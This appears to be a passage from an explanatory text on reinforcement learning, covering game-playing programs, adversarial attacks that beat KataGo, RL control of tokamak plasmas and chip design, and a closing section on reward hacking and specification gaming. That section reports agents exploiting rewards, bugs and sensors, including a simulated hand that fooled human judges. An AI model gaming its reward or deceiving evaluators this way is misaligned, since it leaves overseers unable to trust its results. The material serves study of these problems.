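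The network then learns from the search. For every position in a finished game, training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game, π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The first term improves the estimate of the result. The second makes the network's probabilities more like the search's choices. For instance, if the network gave a move a probability of 0.2 but the search spent 60% of its visits on it, training raises the probability towards 0.6. The next search can then start from better probabilities, which gives the network better choices to copy.

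The reward therefore affects the policy only indirectly. Game results train the value estimate, which guides the search, and the policy learns to imitate the search. REINFORCE instead adjusts the policy directly from the return.

AlphaZero trained at chess for about nine hours and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on the program, puts the number of training games at 44 million, or roughly 1,400 per second. Generating games at this speed required 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and a single chip would have needed about five years to generate them all.

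That earlier report also described a 100-game match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* page, critics objected that Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and that both programs had a fixed minute per move. For the *Science* paper, the researchers gave Stockfish 32 gigabytes and set the time at three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839, scoring about 57% of the points. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves.

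AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on different kinds of hardware, so their chess match did not compare their methods alone. But AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo. In Go, after 13 days of training, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

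AlphaZero often gave up pieces for an advantage that came much later. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice to reward a chess program only for winning. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. The researchers still trained a separate network for each game and built in that game's rules.

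### MuZero: planning without the rules

MuZero (Schrittwieser et al.) had to learn how its games worked. One part of its network turns what the agent has observed into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third produces move probabilities and a value estimate, as in AlphaZero. The tree search uses only these predictions, apart from the list of legal moves for the current position, which the game supplies. During training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead and learns to match its predictions to the real rewards, the search's choices and the later results. Its hidden states don't have to resemble the board or the screen, as long as the predictions are useful for planning.

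MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 0 is random play and 100% is a human tester, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent. It used 20 billion frames of each game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to learn from less experience used a hundredth as much and had a median of 731%. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor, had a median above 100% on 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each.

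Planning helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it kept improving when it searched for up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, it stopped improving at around 100 simulations, perhaps because its model was less accurate. It also played Atari well with a single simulation, which means following its policy without looking ahead. By the end of training, the policy had apparently learned much of what the search had found.

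### Hidden information and long games

In chess, both players see the whole position, and the best move depends only on that. In poker, players hide their cards, and the value of a bet also depends on what the player does with other cards. A player who bets heavily only with strong cards will soon reveal them to opponents. Good play in games with hidden information therefore often has to be partly random.

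DeepMind's AlphaStar played *StarCraft II*, a war game in which players make thousands of decisions and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. It started by imitating human games, because random play would almost never lead to a sensible strategy. It then trained for 44 days in a league of agents, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. It was rewarded mainly for winning, but also for following strategies that people had used. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server, but below the very best.

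OpenAI Five played *Dota 2*, a game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes and each player makes about 20,000 decisions. A reward for winning alone would have come very late, so OpenAI also rewarded intermediate gains such as gold and kills. This departed from Sutton and Barto's advice and required the designers to judge how much each gain was worth. The agents trained with PPO for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years. In April 2019 they beat the world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of its more than 100 characters. They then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games.

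Programs took longer to master Stratego, a board game in which players conceal the identities of their 40 pieces. The best earlier poker programs relied on methods that need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A player can have 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, but more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces in Stratego. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that overcame this problem. It learned by playing itself, and a separate network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos generates likely arrangements of those pieces, simulates play from them and uses the results to adjust its policy.

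The researchers also penalised the policy for moving away from random play, strongly at first and then gradually less. If they relaxed this penalty too quickly, the program improved fast but became predictable and often easy to exploit. Ataraxos won 15 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the program did not adapt to him. Training took 163 million games and cost a few thousand dollars. An earlier project had used about 30 times as many games and 500 times the computing cost without reaching the level of the top players. The same techniques also beat leading players of a faster form of Stratego and set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

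Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. They used a policy gradient method and a reward that depended only on whether the agent won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also ranked first in every weekly table during two months on the public server.

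Small research teams can now build programs that beat the best human players at some games that were too hard a few years ago. The teams still need a fast, accurate simulator. Straka and colleagues wrote one that produces over 40 million frames per second, but few tasks outside games have a comparable simulator.

### What "superhuman" means: the attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In July 2026 it played a match against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, who started each game with a two-stone advantage. Shin won 2–1, according to 华侨网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Most people in Go had expected him to lose even with the extra stones. So KataGo is stronger than any person in ordinary play.

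Yet other programs can beat KataGo while playing badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by rewarding it for winning against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then blocked this strategy and trained another attacker.

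The new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. It lost 97% of games when running 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. It still lost 72% with 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour per move. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

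Amateurs could easily beat this attacker. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and used it to win more than 90% of his online games against a top KataGo program, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone advantage, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker almost completely, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further and it began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of its own. In one of these defences, an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

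| Version of KataGo | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | New trick, giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
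| May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences had some effect. Attackers won less often against versions that searched more, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make an attack require too much computing power to be practical. But every defence failed against a new attacker, and the attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim. Most of the successful attacks were still versions of the ring, which people can easily learn to avoid.

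In their other defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was at fault. Ring attacks beat that program too. The researchers now suspect that the problem is self-play itself. Idealised self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program meets only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. If neither side ever builds such a ring, the program never loses because of one and does not learn to defend against one. The reward for winning was correct throughout, so a better reward would not have fixed this weakness.

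## What has it achieved in engineering?

Engineers have used reinforcement learning to control fusion plasmas, lay out computer chips, find faster algorithms and cool data centres. They must write the reward themselves, because these tasks, unlike games, have no rules that determine who has won. A bad action can damage real equipment, so engineers usually train the agent in a simulator. Success then depends on how well the simulator matches the machine.

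### Controlling plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vacuum chamber surrounded by magnetic coils. Researchers use it to study nuclear fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and the magnetic field keeps it off the walls. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it hold its heat but makes it unstable. If the coils don't correct a drift up or down, it grows exponentially, and the plasma may collapse suddenly. This collapse, called a disruption, can damage the machine.

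A conventional control system starts with coil currents that engineers calculated in advance and adjusts them using feedback. It often uses PID controllers, which respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Sensors can't measure the plasma's shape directly, so a separate program estimates it from magnetic readings. These systems usually work well, but engineers have to redo much of the design for each new plasma shape.

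In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced most of the usual system for controlling a tokamak's plasma with one neural network. They tested it on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland with a chamber 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. The network receives 92 magnetic and electrical measurements, along with targets for the plasma's current, position and shape. It sends a voltage command to each of 19 coils 10,000 times per second. It has to be small because it has 50 microseconds to calculate each set of commands.

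The researchers trained the network with an actor-critic method, running 5,000 copies of a simulator for one to three days. They varied the plasma's properties between runs and added noise and delays to the sensor readings so the policy would tolerate differences between the simulator and the machine. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 10,000 steps per second, a reward 10 milliseconds away counted for only 37% of an immediate one, so training mostly took account of the next few hundredths of a second.

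At each step, the reward program compared the simulated plasma with the targets. It turned each error into a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give one formula for this, with scores xᵢ and weights wᵢ:

R = Σ wᵢ xᵢ exp(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(αxᵢ)

A negative α gives the lowest scores the most influence, so the agent gains most by improving whatever it does worst. With α at −5 and equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.33, well below their average of 0.6. Raising the 0.3 to 0.4 increases the reward to 0.44, while raising the 0.9 to 1.0 instead reduces it slightly, to 0.32.

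A simulated run ended early, with a large penalty, if the plasma or the coils went outside set limits. These included limits on coil current and on the edge safety factor, which describes how the magnetic field twists near the plasma's edge and affects the plasma's stability. A run also ended if it reached situations that the simulator modelled poorly, so the policy learned to avoid those situations.

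In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the network, which the researchers did not adjust further. In the first full test, they considered errors within 5 kiloamperes for the plasma current and 2 centimetres for its shape a reasonable target. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. Other networks trained in the same way produced more complicated shapes, and one kept two separate plasmas in the chamber for 200 milliseconds. When the reward covered only position and current, the agent removed the vertical instability by making the plasma rounder, although nobody had told it to.

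Degrave and colleagues controlled and shaped plasma in an existing machine. They mentioned reactor design only as a future possibility, although people sometimes describe this work as AI designing fusion reactors. They could not guarantee that their controllers would avoid disruptions. For machines that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommended a simpler backup controller or an automatic cut-off.

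The method still had drawbacks compared with conventional control. Some errors persisted throughout an experiment, training was slow, and it was hard to write a reward that was both learnable and precise. Tracey and colleagues revised the reward, gave the agent explicit measures of its present and accumulated errors, and shortened training. In simulation, these changes improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65%, and new experiments on TCV supported these results.

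### Later fusion experiments

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) brought this approach to DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. Their network replaced both the program that estimates the plasma's shape and the PID controllers that correct it. In an early test on the real machine, the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall than intended. The plasma had a higher pressure than expected, and the network was putting 15% less current through the coils. The team then changed how the simulator handled temperature and density. In most later tests, the plasma's edge was on average within 1.2 centimetres of its target. The control was accurate, but these figures don't show that it was better than PID control.

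Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a policy to control plasma shape even when magnetic sensors fail. In each training run, they switched off each sensor with a probability of 30%, so the policy learned to work with whichever sensors remained. It carried out two shape changes on the real DIII-D tokamak, but they compared it with the conventional controller only in a simulator.

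In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to keep a fusion plasma's pressure high while avoiding tearing instability. High pressure can cause this instability, which breaks the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma and often leads to a disruption. The researchers trained the agent with a neural network that had learned from past experiments to predict the plasma's normalised pressure, β, and its likelihood of tearing, T, 25 milliseconds ahead. The reward was β if T was below a threshold k, and k − T otherwise. With k at 0.5 and β at 2, the agent's reward is 2 if T is 0.49, but −0.01 if T is 0.51.

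On the real DIII-D, a conventional controller with a target β of 2.3 lost the plasma to a disruption, while one with a target of 1.7 kept it stable. The learned controller with k at 0.5 also avoided the instability and achieved more pressure over time than the run at 1.7. With k at 0.2, which should have been safer, the plasma became unstable. The controller called for less heating, but the power was already at the operators' minimum. The researchers had not included this minimum in training, so the agent had not learned to allow for it. They reported only one run for each setting, so the comparison is weak evidence.

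In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control how temperature and rotation vary across the plasma. They trained a model on data from about 16,000 past discharges, used it as a simulator to train a policy, and tested the policy in two real discharges on the DIII-D tokamak. The average error was about 14% of the average target for rotation and 42% for electron temperature. They did not run a conventional controller for comparison, and they present the tests as demonstrations.

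The most direct comparison with conventional control comes from EXL-50U, a tokamak belonging to the Chinese energy company ENN. In one set of 251 discharges, 38% ended in a disruption, and vertical drift caused about three-quarters of those. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy with PPO to keep the plasma at the right height. The reward was

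rₜ = |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|

where Z is the plasma's distance from the target height. The agent cannot collect extra reward by letting the plasma drift away and bringing it back, because the gain on the way back at most cancels the earlier loss.

In one simulated test, the learned controller used 32% less voltage than a PID controller but had about twice the accumulated error. Adding a term for past errors, as in PID, reduced the error to less than half of the PID controller's. The researchers then ran a learned controller on the real machine in more than ten discharges. In seven of them, they compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the next 100 milliseconds of learned control. Typical errors were 1 to 5 millimetres with both, and the learned controller used less voltage every time. Because the PID controller always went first, changes in the plasma could explain part of the difference. In one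 discharge, control became noticeably worse as the plasma current fell, because the plasma no longer behaved like the training model.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak* describes tests on EAST, a Chinese tokamak with superconducting coils. Three seconds into a real discharge, Wang and Wang replaced the PID shape controller with a PPO policy. Their reward penalised tracking errors and abrupt voltage changes, but not high coil currents. The policy quickly reduced the errors, but after 2.06 seconds the current in one coil passed its safety limit of 12.5 kiloamperes, and the protection system ended the discharge. The researchers changed how they scaled and filtered the policy's inputs, and a later discharge lasted much longer. They report that their method tracked the plasma's shape more accurately than PID control.

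Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, also worked on EAST, but only in simulation. Their agent had to take a small plasma touching the chamber wall, enlarge it and move it into a "diverted" shape, held off the wall by the magnetic field. An agent could still earn a good reward without trying this, by holding the plasma steady against the wall, so the researchers added a bonus of 1 for each step in the diverted phase, equal to the maximum from all the other reward terms combined. In 1,024 simulated scenarios, the agent formed the diverted shape in 86% and kept it until the end in 58%. At the highest plasma currents, it kept the shape until the end in only 28%, though the researchers think some of those targets may be impossible to reach.

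ITER, a much larger tokamak, is still under construction, so researchers can only simulate its plasma. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained one policy to control both the stored energy and the edge safety factor of an ITER-sized plasma. They then tested it with different physics models and with a false energy reading. A controller that responds to a false reading will bring that reading to the target, which moves the true energy away from the target.

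### The dispute over chip floorplanning

A chip's floorplan sets the positions of its large components, such as blocks of memory. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, had an agent place these blocks on a grid one at a time. Another program then placed the many small components, and the agent received its only reward:

R = −wire length − λ × congestion − γ × density

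Congestion measures how crowded the routes for wires are, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ set how much each matters. Engineers want a fast chip that uses little power, but design software can take many hours to assess a layout properly. Training needs thousands of rewards, so all three terms are quick estimates.

Researchers at Google trained a reinforcement learning agent on blocks from earlier chips before giving it new ones. They reported that in under six hours it produced floorplans at least as good as those of human experts in power use, performance and area. Google has used the method in several generations of its AI chips.

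Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the unreleased parts of Google's method and tested it on public chip designs. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time, generally did better. They also found that Google's code used initial positions from a commercial design program and produced worse results without them. In their tests, the reward was only weakly related to the finished chip's speed and power use, so an agent could earn a higher reward without producing a better chip.

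Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not reproduced their method, because they had not trained the agent on earlier chips, had used far less computing power, and had stopped training too soon. Goldie and colleagues also argued that the test chips used outdated technology. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, added a warning to it in 2023 while it looked into the criticisms. In 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum from the researchers.

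The dispute is unresolved. Google has used the floorplans in real chips, so they are good enough to manufacture, but this does not show that reinforcement learning beats simulated annealing or commercial software given the same time and computing power. The best test would compare all three on Google's original chip blocks, but those designs are confidential.

### Finding algorithms by playing a game

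DeepMind has also turned the search for faster algorithms into single-player games, using programs based on AlphaZero. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of these programs, AlphaTensor. The usual way of multiplying two four-by-four tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications, while a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49.

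AlphaTensor's game starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the whole calculation. Each move picks one multiplication for the algorithm to perform and subtracts its contribution from the array. AlphaTensor wins when every number in the array is zero, which proves that the chosen multiplications give the right answer. Each move earns −1, so the algorithm with the fewest multiplications earns the highest return. AlphaTensor found an algorithm with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

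An algorithm with fewer multiplications doesn't always run faster, so in another experiment the researchers added a reward for shorter running times on a particular chip. The resulting algorithms multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than common methods on the same chip.

AlphaDev searched for faster ways to sort short lists. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) describe a game in which each move adds one basic processor instruction to a program. The reward depends on whether the program sorts its test inputs correctly and how fast it runs. For three items, AlphaDev found a program with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Engineers added its sorting routines to a widely used library for the programming language C++. A program could earn a high reward by passing the tests and still fail on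 other inputs, but three different items have only six possible orders, so a checker can try them all.

### Cooling data centres within fixed limits

Cooling a data centre takes a lot of energy, and overheating can damage its computers. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a system that controls the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. Like a decision-time planner, it then chooses the combination that it predicts will use the least energy while staying within the safety limits.

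The system discards actions when confidence in its predictions is low. The data centre's own control software then checks each remaining command against limits set by the operators. The operators can take back control at any time, and the cooling returns to fixed rules if there is a problem. The operators also kept the system within a narrower range than the one that would have saved the most energy. Its energy savings still grew from about 12% to about 30% over its first months, as it collected more data.

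*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a related method in two commercial facilities, where it cut energy use by about 9% and 13% compared with the existing controllers.

### What the successes have in common

In all these cases, the agent could take only a few kinds of action, and limiting actions like this is also a general way to make agents safer. A plasma controller could set coil voltages, and AlphaDev could add instructions to a program. The number of possible actions can still be enormous. For ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor could choose each of 48 numbers from five values, which gives more than 10³³ possible moves, but each move could only change the array in its game.

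The agents also learned in settings where mistakes had little consequence, using a simulator, past data or a fast check of each solution. AlphaTensor's check was exact, so any solution that passed was sure to work. Plasma simulators are approximate, and several of the failures on real tokamaks happened in conditions that training had left out or modelled badly.

Engineers could also measure success separately from the reward. After an experiment on TCV, for example, they reconstructed the plasma's shape from the recorded data. Such measurements can show that an agent has earned a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Chip designers can measure a finished layout's speed and power use, but these measurements take far too long to serve as the reward.

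When something went wrong, engineers could change the reward, the inputs or the simulator and train the agent again. This was easy with the tokamak controllers because their policies stayed fixed during a discharge, which lasted seconds, and separate protection systems could end the discharge. The controllers set coil voltages, which also gave them no way to stop engineers from replacing them.

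## Why do agents score well without doing what was meant?

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 1 each time it vacuums up dirt and 0 for anything else. It can also tip the dirt back onto the floor. With a discount factor of 0.9, cleaning once and stopping is worth 1. If the robot alternates between cleaning and tipping, it earns 1 on every other step, which is worth

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

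A robot that maximises its return will therefore keep dirtying the floor. It has made no error, because no other policy earns more under this reward.

The designer's true objective was a clean floor. The reward was a proxy, given for an event that usually makes a floor cleaner. Getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking.

This proxy is easy to repair. If tipping earns −1, the loop is worth 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, so cleaning once is better. Or the designer could give a reward of 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor. Keeping the floor clean is then worth 10, while the loop is still worth 5.26. The second repair follows Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what one wants achieved, but it requires a sensor that can detect whether the floor is clean.

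### The boat that never finished the race

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean good racing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning.

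OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

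### A bad measure, a bug and a fooled sensor

By 2020, researchers at DeepMind had collected about 60 such cases. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces them to several causes, of which the reward formula is only one.

In one case, the designers measured the wrong thing. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The agent learned nothing from a reward for success alone, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking. The reward program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which should have been possible only if the arm was holding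 it. But one version measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, this was the underside, so the agent could raise it by flipping the brick over. In another version, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

Other agents have exploited bugs in a game or simulator. *Back to Basics* (2018) describes agents trained to play Atari games with evolution strategies, a method that randomly varies a policy and favours the variations that score well. In *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, one agent triggered a bug that kept the game from advancing to the second round. The platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before its time ran out. The researchers did not know why. The score was a reasonable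 measure of play as long as the game worked properly.

An agent can also fool a sensor. In one of DeepMind's simulated tasks, an agent called R2D3 had to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of DeepMind's list, describes how R2D3 pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after the block had moved away. OpenAI had suggested demonstrations as a remedy for failures like the boat's, since an agent that only copied people would finish the race. R2D3 had learned from people's demonstrations of the right strategy, but it was still maximising a reward, and the trick earned that reward too.

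Replacing the defined reward with a reward model doesn't remove the problem. In one experiment, a simulated hand trained from human judgements hovered between the camera and an object, so that it looked to the judges as if it was grasping the object.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that none of this is a fault in the learning algorithm. If an experiment is meant to test the algorithm, an unexpected way to score is a good sign. They place the flipped brick on the same spectrum of unexpected solutions as AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, and they know of no objective way to separate the welcome solutions from the unwelcome ones. AlphaGo's move was welcome because its designers wanted it to win at Go, and winning was what they rewarded.

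### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

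J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π would raise the proxy return but lower the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising its return can never lower the true return.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning each room is truly worth 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. It gives no credit for some improvements, but it never scores a worse choice above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

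Ignoring small differences in value can also make a proxy reward hackable. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. The same proxy becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it still ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

These proxies are safe only if the robot has just those eight options. If it can also act at random, it could clean the attic half the time and clean nothing else, which has an expected true value of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives these policies values of 0.5 and 0, so it ranks the worse policy higher and is now hackable.

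Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that may choose their actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The first kind of proxy is as hard to write as the true reward, and the second is useless for training.

The proof relies on writing a policy's expected return as a sum over states and actions. Each term is the reward for taking an action in a state, multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action there. Two rewards that rank policies differently give these counts different weights. If the agent can make small changes to its policy in every direction, some change will shift the counts so that one return rises and the other falls.

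The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the highest possible return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction. It does not apply to a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. For such a set, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this part of the proof by excluding a special case in which the policies differ along only one dimension.

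The same paper proves a similar result for simulators and learned models of the environment. Even with the right reward, an inaccurate model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order if the agent can choose from a large enough set. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not always prevent this. A looser standard of safety can be met, but only within a limited planning horizon.

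### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not how likely training is to move from the better policy to the worse one, or how much worse the result would be. A proxy counts as hackable even if the loss is tiny and no training run would ever reach either policy.

The definition is also symmetric, so a proxy reward can count as hackable because it gives a low score to a policy that would be excellent by the true standard. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Missing such a policy is much less worrying than finding one with a high proxy reward and terrible results. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

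The tokamak controllers worked well even though their rewards were almost certainly hackable in this sense. A reward made of a few weighted errors is very unlikely to rank every possible policy correctly.

Collections of failures can't show how common hacking is either. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for surprising results and selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so runs that went as planned were left out. Skalse and colleagues cite a more systematic study, in which optimising a proxy led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings, but its researchers had constructed the proxies to study this problem. Together, the theorem and the anecdotes support the conclusion that a designer can't assume a proxy is safe just because it looks reasonable, and has to check what the agent does with it.

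### Bonuses for progress

Popov's robot arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for success, and many other tasks are also hard to learn this way. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which adds bonuses for progress towards the goal. These bonuses are a common cause of loops, in which an agent keeps collecting a bonus instead of reaching the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half. A soccer-playing robot that earned a bonus for touching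 the ball learned to stay beside it and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example of the bicycle problem. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. A designer who wants faster learning adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this forever, so its total reward eventually exceeds the one-time reward of 100 for reaching the goal.

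The solution is to charge for lost progress at the same rate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted total is

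[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. The total bonus depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. In the bicycle example, a move back now gives a reward of −4 instead of −1. Going forward and back gives −2 in total, as it did before the designer added any bonuses.

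Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can alter the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use a different bonus without altering the best policy.

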